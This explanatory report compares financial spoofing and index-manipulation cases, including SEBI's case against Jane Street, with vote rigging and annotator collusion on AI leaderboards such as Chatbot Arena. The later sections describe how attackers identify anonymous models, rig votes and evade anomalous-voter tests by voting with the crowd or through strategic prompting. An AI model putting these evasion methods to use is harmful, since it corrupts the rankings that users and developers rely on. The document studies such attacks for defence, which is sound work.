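Coscia's pattern was easy to measure because one trader used two very different order sizes in the same market. Later spoofers avoided some of these signs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, sued Mingran Wang over trading in more than 150 rarely traded securities between 2021 and 2024. According to the SEC (2026) complaint, Wang placed nine false sell orders for 100 shares each one morning, which lowered the best offer from $7.38 to about $7.05. Wang then bought 4,400 shares. The false orders totalled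 only 900 shares, so a search for large cancelled orders beside small trades would have missed them. Wang cancelled eight of the false orders within seconds but left the last one open for 40 minutes.

Wang placed the false orders through one broker and made the real trades through another, often in a spouse's account. In 2016, a broker that could see both Wang's account and a brother's account had warned Wang about trades between them. In the later scheme, neither broker could see both the false orders and the trades that profited from them.

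Wang's notes show a plan to avoid detection by varying the pattern, trading less often and accepting some losses. Each of these tactics makes spoofing less profitable, so surveillance can limit the damage even when it doesn't catch the spoofer. The scheme still made about $1.3 million. It was also conspicuous, because Wang accounted for all the trading in the security on the two days that the SEC describes in detail. Wang pleaded guilty in June 2026, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

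Other defendants spread their orders more widely. Bloomberg Law's *Puerto Rico Day Trader Faked Orders to Steer Prices, SEC Says* (2026) reports that the SEC sued Harsh Patel, who allegedly used at least ten brokerage accounts and many small orders to make more than $5 million. Finance Magnates' *How One Trader's Spoofing Scheme Cost Him $357K in Penalties* describes another SEC case, in which a trader named Cole spread false orders across several related options.

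Investigators have to combine records across accounts and markets to find such patterns. The CFTC moved its market surveillance unit into its enforcement division and began using more data. Markets Media's *CFTC Ramps Up Anti-Spoofing* (2018) reports that the agency then filed 26 manipulation cases in a year, compared with an average of about six a year from 2009 to 2017. The increase may reflect greater effort as well as better detection. CME Group now tells its reviewers to consider a trader's activity in related markets. Its examples of prohibited conduct include placing orders in one market to trigger trading algorithms in another, where the trader already has an order waiting.

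Spoofers can also divide the work among themselves. In July 2025 a British tribunal upheld fines and bans for three traders who had coordinated false orders in Italian government bond futures, according to Patomak's *Spoofing Enforcement Cases and Steps to Protect Your Firm*.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The CFTC narrowed its enforcement work in 2025 to concentrate on fraud, manipulation and harm to customers. It closed about half of its open matters and merged nine specialised task forces into two, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement*. Spoofing remained one of the five priorities its enforcement director set out in spring 2026, as Clifford Chance (2026) reports. FIA found no sign that the exchanges were relaxing their own supervision rules.

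In May 2026, Sidney Lebental agreed to pay $200,000 and stop trading for a month over alleged spoofing in Treasury futures, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026). The SEC's settled cases include *Artur Khachatryan* (2025), which concerns two years of alleged spoofing that made about $374,000, and *Frank M. Cerisano Jr* (2026), which concerns four years of alleged spoofing that made about $1.1 million.

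Many investigations begin with whistleblowers rather than surveillance. Whistleblowers account for about a third of the CFTC's leads and 30% of its open investigations, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Enforcement Reset*. These figures cover all kinds of misconduct, not only spoofing.

### The counterpart in annotation data

A developer could compare a rater's votes on a suspected target with that rater's other votes, much as some tests for anomalous voters on chatbot leaderboards do. Suppose a rater chooses one company's model in 95 of 100 comparisons, while other raters choose it half the time against the same opponents. If this rater agrees with the others about every other model, the contrast resembles the one between Coscia's fill rates on small and large orders. But annotation data contain nothing like the small orders, which showed what Coscia stood to gain from the large ones. Without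 such evidence, a developer may be unable to tell a paid colluder from someone who sincerely prefers the model, because their votes could be identical.

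## Index options in India: trades in one market checked against positions in another

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, has accused the American trading firm Jane Street of moving an index of bank shares to profit from options on that index. SEBI could see the firm's positions in both markets, so it could calculate how much the firm stood to gain from a move in the index. Jane Street denies manipulation, and an appeal tribunal was still hearing the case in October 2026.

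### How a loss on shares can pay off in options

A share index is a weighted average of its members' prices. Bank Nifty, the main index in this case, covers 12 Indian banks. A call option on the index pays if the index is above a chosen level, the strike, when the option expires, and a put option pays if it is below. A trader who buys puts and sells calls is betting on a fall.

On 17 January 2024, an expiry day, turnover in Bank Nifty options was 353 times the turnover in the shares of the banks in the index. SEBI measured the options by their cash equivalent, the value of shares that would gain or lose as much from a small move in the index. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded the shares of all three of the index's top members. A purchase big enough to move the share prices can therefore be small compared with a position in the options.

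Suppose a trader buys 1,000 crore rupees of the member shares (a crore is 10 million), which lifts the index from 50,000 to 50,500. At that level, the trader takes a bearish options position equivalent to 7,000 crore. The trader then sells the shares, and the index returns to 50,000. If the trader bought every share at the top and sold it at the bottom, the shares lose about 10 crore, but the options gain about 70 crore. For a fall of a fraction m,

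profit = m × (O − S),

where O is the size of the bearish options position and S is the value of the shares. If O equals S, the trader gains nothing by moving the index. The relative size of the two positions is therefore more informative than the fact that they point in opposite directions.

### SEBI's allegations

SEBI began its inquiry in April 2024, after press reports about a US lawsuit in which Jane Street accused another firm of using its secret strategy for Indian options. SEBI's interim order of 3 July 2025, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), alleges that on 15 days Jane Street bought bank shares and futures early in the day while building a bearish options position, then sold the shares and futures. It also alleges that on six other days the firm traded heavily towards the close to push an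 index in the direction that suited its expiring options.

SEBI examined 17 January 2024 in most detail:

| Market | Morning | Afternoon | Result for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank shares and related futures | Bought 4,370 crore | Sold 5,372 crore | Lost 62 crore |
| Bank Nifty options | Added 32,115 crore of bearish exposure | Exposure peaked at about 13:53, then shrank | Gained 735 crore |

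The options exposure Jane Street added in the morning was 7.3 times its purchases of shares and futures. If the index had fallen 1%, the firm would have gained about ₹321 crore on the options and lost ₹44 crore on the shares and futures. It was the largest net buyer in the morning and the largest net seller in the afternoon, and it accounted for roughly 15–25% of trading in most of the banks' shares.

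The index opened 3% lower that day after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. It rose by about 600 points in the first eight minutes, while Jane Street bought 572 crore rupees' worth of shares and futures in six of its major stocks. The index closed about 1% below its opening level.

The main example of the second pattern is 10 July 2024. Jane Street sold about 2,800 crore of shares and futures in the last hour and held 44,154 crore of bearish options exposure at the close. SEBI describes a sharp fall in the index during that hour, but a table in the order shows Bank Nifty futures rising slightly, from 52,283 to 52,312, between the firm's first and last sales. The sales may still have kept the index lower than it would otherwise have been.

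In February 2025 the National Stock Exchange (NSE), on SEBI's instructions, warned Jane Street to stop such trading. SEBI alleges that the firm nevertheless pushed the Nifty, a broader index, near the close of trading on three days in May. On 15 May it used futures and avoided the shares themselves, which SEBI interpreted as an attempt to appear compliant.

SEBI impounded 4,843 crore rupees, or about $570 million according to Fortune (2025). This was Jane Street's entire profit on the relevant index options over the 21 days, without deducting its losses on shares and futures. SEBI also barred the firm from trading until the money was in escrow, according to its *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025). SEBI issued the order before the firm could respond, and promised to release the money if a full investigation found no manipulation.

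### What the price-impact figures measure

To show that Jane Street moved prices, SEBI compared the price of each of the firm's trades with the last traded price and added up the differences. By this measure, the firm's share purchases on the morning of 17 January pushed the index up by 49,048 points, while everyone else's trades pushed it down by 49,194. The index stood at about 47,000, so neither figure can be how far anyone really moved it.

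The totals are so large because the measure counts the same small movement many times. Suppose buyers bid 100.00 for a share and sellers ask 100.10. One trader buys at 100.10, then someone else sells at 100.00, and this happens 50 times. The purchases add up to an impact of +5.00 and the sales to −5.00, although the price ends where it started. For ICICI Bank, SEBI calculated an impact of +1,652.85 rupees for Jane Street and −1,659.30 for everyone else, while the share price fell by 6.45.

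The figure for everyone else is also not independent evidence. SEBI calculated it by subtracting Jane Street's impact from the total price change, so the two figures had to be nearly equal and opposite. Jane Street's own figure does show that the firm often paid more than the last price to buy quickly, as either a manipulator or an honest trader in a hurry would.

### Jane Street's reply: index arbitrage

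Jane Street disputed the findings within days, as Informist's *Jane Street disputes SEBI's interim order on stock market manipulation* (2025) reported. The firm describes the trades as index arbitrage, which means buying an asset where it is cheap and selling its equivalent where it is expensive.

Suppose share prices imply an index level of 50,000, but option prices imply 50,500. An arbitrageur buys 1,000 crore of the shares and sells the same amount of the index through options. If the index ends at 49,000, the shares lose 20 crore and the options gain 30 crore. If it ends at 51,000, the shares gain 20 crore and the options lose 10 crore. The profit is 10 crore either way. Arbitrage produces opposite positions in linked markets, and often a loss in one of them. SEBI argues that Jane Street's share trades had no economic rationale on their own, but the same is true of either side of any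 arbitrage, taken alone.

The prices in SEBI's order support part of this defence. A call minus a put with the same strike pays the index level minus the strike, so the strike plus the call price minus the put price gives the index level that the options imply. For the 47,000 strike on 17 January 2024:

| End of minute | Call | Put | Level implied by options | Actual index | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
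| 09:15 | 479.90 | 144.90 | 47,335 | 46,814 | 521 |
| 09:17 | 302.70 | 193.30 | 47,109 | 47,015 | 95 |
| 09:20 | 347.90 | 111.00 | 47,237 | 47,144 | 93 |
| 09:22 | 308.05 | 121.55 | 47,187 | 47,177 | 10 |

In the first minute, option prices implied an index level about 1% higher than share prices did. An arbitrageur would have bought shares and sold the index through options, as Jane Street did, and those trades would have helped to close the gap. SEBI says the firm's purchases made calls more expensive and puts cheaper. But between 09:15 and 09:17, the call lost more than a third of its price and the put became more expensive, even though the index rose by 200 points.

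Arbitrage explains the rest of the day less well. The gap had almost closed by 09:22, although it may have reopened later, and Jane Street kept buying until 11:47. The sizes of its positions didn't match either. In the first eight minutes, the firm added 8,751 crore of bearish options exposure, about 15 times its purchases of shares and futures in the six major members. One innocent explanation is that the options were overpriced and the share market was too small to hedge everything the firm sold. That would have left the firm with a large bet on a fall, which is legal but would have given it a reason to want prices to fall.

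Jane Street had told SEBI in August 2024 that the trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta", where delta is the sensitivity of a position to the index. The morning purchases fit this explanation, because they offset part of the bearish options position. The afternoon sales are harder to explain, because the firm began selling at 11:49, while its bearish exposure in the expiring options was still growing. The sales therefore made its overall position more bearish, unless it held offsetting positions elsewhere.

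SEBI's choice of days also leaves a gap in the evidence. It ranked trading days by Jane Street's profit on Bank Nifty options, took the top 30 and kept the 19 that were expiry days. It found the alleged patterns on 17 of those, and added one day from an earlier review. High profits on these days are to be expected, since SEBI selected for them, and the 18 days account for only about a quarter of the firm's profit on Bank Nifty options over the period. A better test would be whether the same trading occurred on days when the firm lost money, or in the accounts of other arbitrage firms. SEBI compares Jane Street's trading volume with the next-largest participant's, but does not compare their ratios of options to shares.

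### The appeal

Jane Street took the case to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, where it argued in September 2026 that earlier reviews by the NSE and SEBI had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). SEBI's order mentions a report the NSE submitted in November 2024 but does not give its conclusion. A new SEBI team began a more detailed examination the next month and decided by February that the trading appeared to break the rules. If the earlier reviewers did clear the firm, people with access to much the same records reached opposite conclusions.

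Jane Street repeated its denial at a hearing covered by Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). It also asked SEBI for order logs and details of its counterparties. The logs could help it test how much its trades moved prices, and the counterparty details could show whether small investors or other trading firms had lost money to it. SEBI replied on 6 October that Jane Street already had enough material and should explain its trades, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). On 21 October the tribunal reserved its decision on the request, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

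### Two interim orders from 2026

In September 2026 SEBI froze 28.12 crore rupees in a case involving the stockbroker Prrsaar Sampada. Surveillance systems at SEBI and the NSE had raised alerts because the broker was making unusually large profits on stock options while losing money on futures in the same stocks, according to Prokerala's *SEBI cracks down on alleged futures-options manipulation, freezes Rs 28.12 crore* (2026). The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports SEBI's allegation that alternating futures trades distorted the prices of less liquid stocks and triggered profitable options orders.

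An alert based on gains in one market and losses in another will also flag honest arbitrageurs, so SEBI needed further evidence. Prrsaar stopped the trading in its own account after the NSE contacted it in February and March. SEBI then found a similar pattern in the accounts of a related company, Chaubara Eats. An honest arbitrageur could also move its business to another company, but doing so after a warning looks more like evasion. SEBI could argue this only because it knew the two companies were related.

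Indian exchanges introduced a closing auction on 3 August 2026. It runs from 15:20 to 15:30 and sets the closing prices of eligible shares, which determine the payoff of expiring index options. On 13 August, when Sensex options expired, the index jumped 362 points in about two seconds and later 405 points in 28 seconds. It closed at 78,080, about 250 points above its reference price. Six days later, SEBI acted against Copthall Mauritius Investment, a JPMorgan unit, and the broker Mansi Share and Stock Broking. It alleges that they used aggressive share orders to influence the index and benefit their derivatives positions, according to Prokerala's *SEBI flags alleged manipulation in first Closing Auction Session order* (2026).

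Business Today's *CAS manipulation case* (2026) reports that Deepak Shenoy, who runs the investment firm CapitalMind, questioned whether orders at the most extreme permitted prices are evidence of manipulation by themselves. Everyone whose order succeeds in this kind of auction trades at a single price, so a buyer who must complete a purchase can bid the maximum and still pay only the common price. The options positions are stronger evidence than the bids because they show whether the bidder would gain from a higher close. However, the bidder could still have been buying shares to hedge or replace expiring contracts.

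### The Supreme Court's Reliance ruling

In May 2026 India's Supreme Court rejected SEBI's fraud allegations in an older case with a similar structure. In November 2007 Reliance Industries sold about 5% of its subsidiary Reliance Petroleum. Before the sale, it made arrangements with 12 entities that used futures to bet that the subsidiary's shares would fall, according to ARY News' *Reliance gets relief in fraud case* (2026). SEBI argued that Reliance sold shares in the last minutes of trading to lower the price at which the futures settled. SEBI estimated that this added about 513 crore rupees to Reliance's profit, according to LiveLaw (2026).

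The court accepted that the futures were a valid hedge against a fall in the price of the shares Reliance planned to sell. It also reasoned that a company trying to depress the price could have sold many more shares at lower prices, and that Reliance had little reason to harm a business it still owned about 70% of. SEBI had not met the "higher burden of proof" for manipulation, according to CourtBook. The court cancelled an order to repay 447 crore with interest but upheld a 25 crore penalty for disclosure violations, Outlook Business reports.

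Knowing who held the futures and who profited was therefore not enough. Reliance's shareholding was much larger than its hedge, so O − S was negative and a lasting fall would have cost it money. This argument is weaker for a brief fall at settlement, which costs nothing to an owner who keeps the shares. Jane Street had the reverse position, with bearish options exposure several times the value of the shares and futures it bought.

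The ruling could still help Jane Street, because SEBI's order repeatedly relies on the "preponderance of probability", meaning that manipulation was more likely than not. That may be enough to freeze money during an investigation, but a final finding may have to meet the higher standard.

### What the regulator could see

All these cases depended on records of who held each position. In the LIBOR cases, a bank's submission did not show which contracts would gain value from it, but SEBI could follow the same trader through shares, futures and options minute by minute and calculate the gain or loss in each.

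SEBI also had to combine accounts, because Jane Street traded in India through four companies. Indian rules don't allow foreign portfolio investors to buy and sell the same shares within a day, so an Indian subsidiary made those trades. It lost ₹287 crore on shares between January 2023 and March 2025, while a Singapore company in the group made ₹31,416 crore on index options. Anyone who looked at either company alone would have missed the connection. SEBI first linked the companies through the janestreet.com email addresses on their account forms, then confirmed the link from their financial statements. A coalition that wanted to hide would avoid using the same email domain.

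### Facts a feedback platform could collect

A feedback platform could record who owns or controls each account, who pays the person using it, and which items that person or their employer has a stake in. Payment details and shared devices can link accounts that use different names. The platform would also need to know who made each item and who benefits from a higher score, including anyone who has bet on the result.

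The platform could then recalculate the aggregate without each linked group. Suppose a chatbot wins 560 of 1,000 comparisons, and 40 accounts paid by one contractor cast 120 of the votes, all for that chatbot. Without those votes, it wins 440 of 880, so the group raised its win rate from 50% to 56%. If the contractor also works for the chatbot's developer, the platform knows the size of the shift and who gained from it. It could remove those votes under a conflict-of-interest rule without proving that anyone lied.

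Such a link doesn't prove dishonesty, and checking for one can miss manipulators who have a political motive or take payment in a way that the platform can't see. Platforms lack a regulator's power to demand bank records. Collecting employers' names and payment details also intrudes on the privacy of honest annotators and may discourage volunteers.

Annotation data also lack the trading losses that drew attention to Prrsaar, but a platform could create a similar cost by paying annotators a bonus for agreeing with trusted answers on some items. An annotator who earns the bonus everywhere except on one company's answers would be giving up money to support or oppose that company, though someone with a sincere but unusual opinion of the company would lose the same bonuses.

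## Chatbot Arena: rigged votes and how many a ranking can withstand

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a voter loses nothing by casting a false vote. Researchers have used simulations to estimate how many such votes would move a model up the ranking and how well a statistical test would identify the people casting them. In 2026 two researchers instead calculated how many undetected false votes a ranking can withstand.

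### Blind votes and ranks

Visitors to the site enter a prompt, compare two anonymous models' answers, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote.

The site turns these battles into scores with the Bradley-Terry model and gives each score a confidence interval to allow for chance. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*).

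Honest voters often disagree, so one surprising vote is weak evidence of rigging. When graduate students judged a sample of the battles that visitors had voted on, they agreed with the visitors 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time.

Blind voting is the site's main protection, because people can't favour a model they don't recognise. The site also discards conversations in which a model's name appears, but people can often still tell which model wrote an anonymous answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified the model with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models they tested.

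### How many votes move a model

Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated an attacker who votes only when the target model seems to be in the battle, and always votes for it. They added these votes to 1.67 million real ones from about 477,000 users and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles.

| Change in rank | False votes | Battles the attacker had to start |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
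| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer real votes. The model in last place had 2,443 votes, compared with 47,703 for the model in fifth. The researchers write that moving a top model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their results include two exceptions, at 1,236 and 3,125 votes.

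An attacker who votes only when the target model appears has to start many battles, because the site chooses the models. With 129 models and an even draw, a given model appears in 2 of every 129 battles, or 1.6%. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who votes in the other 98% too, without waiting for the target to appear. This attacker identifies both models in every battle and votes whichever way helps the target most.

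The test used about 1.7 million votes covering 129 models. After 20,000 new battles, target models rose by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in battles that included the target. When the target appeared in none of the new battles, it still rose five or six places. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced the gains by only about one place.

The paper's abstract says hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but the ten-place gain took up to 20,000 votes. An attacker who voted only in the target's battles would have cast about 310 votes in the same period. Voting in every battle therefore gains more places per battle but far fewer per false vote, and it leaves many more false votes for a detector to find.

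### Why votes on other models matter

A model's Bradley-Terry score depends on its opponents' scores, so a vote between two models can also change a third model's score. Suppose A and C have fought 100 battles and won 50 each, as have C and D, and B has won 52 of its 100 battles against D. A, C and D then have equal scores, and B's score is higher by ln(52/48), or 0.08.

Now someone adds five false votes for C over D. C's record against D becomes 55–50, which puts C ahead of D by ln(55/50), or 0.095. A's score rises with C's because their record against each other is still even. B's lead over D is still 0.08, so A overtakes B, although neither was in any of the five battles.

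Each model on the real leaderboard has been compared with many others, which reduces the effect of any one vote. It also means a platform can't protect a model's rank by checking only the votes that involve that model.

### The anomalous-voter test

Chiang and colleagues proposed a test that compares a voter's choices with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. For each pair, a vote counts as 1 if it favours the model listed second, 0 if it favours the one listed first, and something in between for a tie. Each new vote then gets a p-value, a measure of how surprising it is:

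p = (1 + number of earlier votes at least as high) / (1 + number of earlier votes).

If 199 of 999 earlier voters preferred the second model, a new vote for it has a p-value of 200/1,000, or 0.2. The test combines a voter's p-values with a method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ).

Surprising votes make M grow faster. The site compares M with a threshold at five points in the voter's first 100 votes, chosen at random so that manipulators can't prepare for the checks. The threshold rises with the number of votes. The thresholds below are for a setting that should flag at most 10% of honest voters.

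| Votes | M if every p is 0.2 | M if every p is 0.5 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 14 | 35 |
| 20 | 64 | 28 | 60 |
| 100 | 322 | 139 | 243 |

A voter who keeps choosing a model that 20% of others chose passes the threshold between 10 and 20 votes, but one who keeps choosing a model that half of others chose never reaches it. Based on the threshold at 100 votes, the test can catch a voter whose p-value is the same on every vote only if that value is below about 0.30. The test is much better at detecting support for a weak model than for a strong one because it measures whether each vote is unusual, not whether the votes always favour the same model.

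The published formula also can't detect someone who promotes a model that is always listed first. A vote for the first-listed model counts as 0, and every earlier vote was at least that high, so its p-value is always 1 and it adds nothing to M. Running the test in both directions would fix this.

Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 users who had typed gibberish or repeated the same prompt, and 25 who seemed normal. According to the full results in *Chatbot Arena*, it flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second. At a looser setting, it flagged 21 and eight. The paper reports a 90% true positive rate, but that figure matches the share of flagged users who were abnormal, 13 of 14. At the stricter setting, the test caught only 52% of the abnormal users. If 1% of all voters were abnormal, about 12% of the users flagged at that setting would be abnormal. All 25 abnormal users in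 the trial were spammers, so it doesn't measure how well the test finds people trying to promote a model. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar site for questions about scientific literature, adopted the same test.

### Voting with the crowd, except on the target

Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a related test of a voter's whole record. It multiplies the probabilities that an honest user would have cast each vote, then compares the product with those of many simulated honest users. It flags the voter if fewer than 1% of the simulated records are as improbable.

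This test caught attackers who always chose the target and otherwise voted at random. It missed attackers who followed the public leaderboard in battles without the target. In 100 battles, such an account would cast one or two false votes and about 98 that look like everyone else's. A coalition with hundreds of accounts could cast all the false votes it needed while keeping each account's record ordinary.

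Attackers lose little influence by disguising their votes. In one of Min and colleagues' simulations, attackers who voted falsely only in the target's battles gained about five places, whether they abstained from the other battles or voted in them like normal users. When attackers who otherwise rigged every battle made about 20% of their votes normal, the test's detection accuracy fell to 20%, while they lost less than 15% of their gain.

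Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to the published leaderboard scores to expose accounts that vote according to them. Suppose users prefer A to B 60% of the time, but the published scores imply 45%. In 100 battles, honest users would choose A about 60 times, while accounts following the scores would choose it about 45 times. The researchers found that more noise exposed more attackers, but also put more models in the wrong order for everyone else. If each user saw different noise, colluding users could remove much of it by averaging their copies.

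Min and colleagues tested two simpler defences. Suspending accounts after 100 abstentions in a row cut the gain by about 80% for attackers who abstained whenever the target model was absent, but attackers can avoid suspension by voting at random instead. The other defence discarded any vote for a model that its opponent was expected to beat more than 70% of the time. Attackers who rigged every battle still gained six or seven places, down from about ten. This filter also discards honest votes for weaker models. If A beats B 75% of the time, the filter keeps A's wins and removes all of B's, which exaggerates A's lead.

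### What detection costs the attacker

Huang, Nasr and colleagues accept that nobody can stop an attacker who has enough money to hire many real voters. They judge defences by how much they raise the price:

cost = s + a × ⌈N/m⌉ + uN.

Here s is the cost of learning to recognise the models, estimated at no more than $440. N is the number of battles or votes needed, m is the number one account can make before the site blocks it, a is the price of an account, and u is the cost of each battle or vote. With no defences, one account is enough and u is close to zero, so the attack costs little more than $440.

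Moving a model from fifth place to first took 206,000 battles. If the site limited each account to 100 battles, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts. A voter test that blocked accounts after 20 false votes would not raise that number, because each account would cast only one or two false votes. The test matters more when an account can start thousands of battles.

By early 2025, Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and limits on use, and it was adding logins and puzzles that are hard for bots. At the time, it knew of no attempt to rig the leaderboard. Both research teams had warned the site in 2024 and ran their attacks only on copies of the data.

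### Rankings that a few votes can change

Some leaderboard positions depend on very few votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched for the votes that most influence a ranking. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, they could change which model came first by reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine.

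These figures don't show that three dishonest visitors could take over the leaderboard, because the researchers could see every vote and choose which ones to change. A visitor can't alter old votes or choose which models appear. When the researchers changed 30 votes at random, the overall ranking hardly moved.

The result shows that the top two models were almost tied, so their order was uncertain even with honest votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that putting a model ahead by more than the margin of error took 13 times as many changes as simply putting it ahead, on average across their datasets. Arena's shared ranks give similar protection, but only to readers who look at them instead of the raw order of the scores.

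Other datasets were more stable. In MT-Bench, a smaller collection of human judgments, changing the leader took reversing 46 of the 3,355 votes, or 1.4%. An earlier study also measured how many votes it takes to change the top of a ranking. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that the share of votes needed was nearly the same for human and AI judges, which suggests that careless human voters are not the main cause of the fragility.

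### Honest votes on chosen prompts

A group can also move a ranking without casting false votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategic prompting. Members write only prompts that suit the target model, then vote for the answer they actually prefer. They don't need to know which models they are judging.

The researchers used about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each target model, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of battles in that language, keeping the original results. Some models rose 15 places, including one that went from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts and another that went from 38th to 23rd with Croatian prompts. Adding as few as 500 prompts could change a model's rank.

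The language results may exaggerate the effect. The researchers considered any language with at least 20 battles, so a model's best language could partly reflect luck, and copying a few lucky wins thousands of times makes that luck look like skill. Models still rose by up to 14 places when the researchers grouped prompts by broader traits, such as whether they required creativity or mathematics. This is better evidence because these groups should contain many more battles.

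A larger leaderboard is harder to manipulate, but only in proportion to its number of votes. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, about 50 times as many as the test data, so an effect that took 500 prompts in the test might take about 25,000 on Arena.

Comparing these voters with other people who saw the same answers would not expose them, because their votes are sincere. The anomalous-voter test compares votes on the same pair of models across all prompts, so it might flag some of them, because a model that is weak overall may often win in Hungarian. But it would also flag honest Hungarian speakers for the same reason.

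The mix of prompts is a better signal. A sudden rise in Hungarian prompts would be easy to notice, although a rise in creative prompts, for example, would look more natural. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues recommend grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that flooding a group doesn't increase its influence. But equal weights would make small groups more attractive to people casting false votes. If a group of 200 votes counted as much as one of 50,000, each false vote in the small group would have about 250 times the influence. Weights based on normal use would avoid this problem.

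### Certified corruption budgets

Since some false votes will escape detection, a platform could publish how many each ranking can withstand. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) calls this number the corruption tolerance. Suppose the platform claims that model A is better than model B, with a tolerance of 500 and an error rate of 5%. Then, with a probability of at least 95%, either A is better or more than 500 of the votes between A and B are corrupt.

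The guarantee covers every moment at once, even if people check the leaderboard daily or attackers watch the published tolerance and cast all their votes in one burst. "Better" means that A had an advantage over B at some point. If the models' chances of winning don't change, that is the same as being better now. A second version of the method certifies that A has been ahead on average so far.

The calculation is based on an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on A before every vote. For a bet of size λ, a win for A multiplies the money by 1 + λ/2, a win for B multiplies it by 1 − λ/2, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If A is no better than B, these bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. So if the votes are honest, reaching 20 units is enough evidence that A is better than B, at a 5% error rate.

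False votes can make the gambler rich, but each one has a limited effect. A forged vote, meaning an extra one that no genuine user cast, multiplies the money by at most 1 + λ/2. The tolerance is the number of times the site could divide the gambler's money K by this factor and still have 20 units left:

tolerance = ln(K/20) / ln(1 + λ/2), rounded down.

The logarithm in the denominator is the most evidence that one forged vote can fake. An altered vote can fake about twice as much. If an attacker changes a genuine vote for B to a vote for A, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ/2 instead of 1 − λ/2, so the logarithm becomes ln[(1 + λ/2) / (1 − λ/2)].

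Suppose A wins 55% of 10,000 votes, with no ties, and λ is 0.05. The gambler's money is then

K = 1.025⁵⁵⁰⁰ × 0.975⁴⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 3.2 billion.

| | Forged votes | Altered votes |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one vote can multiply K by | 1.025 | 1.051 |
| Tolerance after 10,000 votes | 764 | 377 |
| Approximate ceiling for any valid method | 1,000 | 500 |

The ceiling exists because an attacker could fake the result in the example. If A and B were equally good, 9,000 honest votes would split about 4,500 to 4,500, and adding 1,000 forged votes for A would make the result 5,500 to 4,500. No method could distinguish this from a real lead using the votes alone, so none can be guaranteed to withstand many more than 1,000 forgeries. Altering 500 votes in an even split of 10,000 would produce the same result.

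The tolerance approaches the ceiling as votes accumulate. With 100,000 votes at the same win rate and a smaller bet of 0.02, the tolerance is 9,246 forged votes, and the ceiling is 10,000. The best bet depends on A's true win rate, which the site doesn't know, so Khosravi and Huo run 14 bets of different sizes and combine them. In the 10,000-vote example, the combined bets would tolerate about 700 forged votes.

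A platform has to choose the certificate that matches the type of manipulation. In simulations with two equally good models, an attacker altered the first 20 votes against the favoured model. With the combined bets, the certificate for forged votes then made a false claim 94% of the time, while the one for altered votes stayed within its 5% limit. Fake accounts produce forged votes, whereas altered votes would require access to the records, or people who change their genuine choices after seeing the answers.

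### The test on 1.8 million votes

Khosravi and Huo applied the method to 1.8 million Arena votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Among the four pairs they followed over time, the clearly separated ones could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, or half as many altered ones. The closest pair could withstand about 200 forged votes.

They also replayed real votes on three pairs of models while an attacker promoted the slightly worse model in each. The figures are the share of replays in which each method certified the wrong order.

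| Method | No false votes | 100 forged | 400 forged | 100 altered | 400 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence interval | 7% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Certificate for forged votes | 0% | 1% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Certificate for altered votes | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The ordinary interval's error rate exceeded the intended 5% even without an attack, because the researchers recalculated the interval as votes arrived and each recalculation was another chance for error.

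This protection leaves most comparisons undecided. When the researchers made claims about all 129 models at once, they could certify an order for 613 of the 8,256 pairs, or about 7%. The undecided pairs included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models at the time.

An attacker can also undermine a true claim by forging votes for the weaker model. This lowers the tolerance without making the site certify anything false. Removing the certificate takes roughly as many forged votes as the tolerance.

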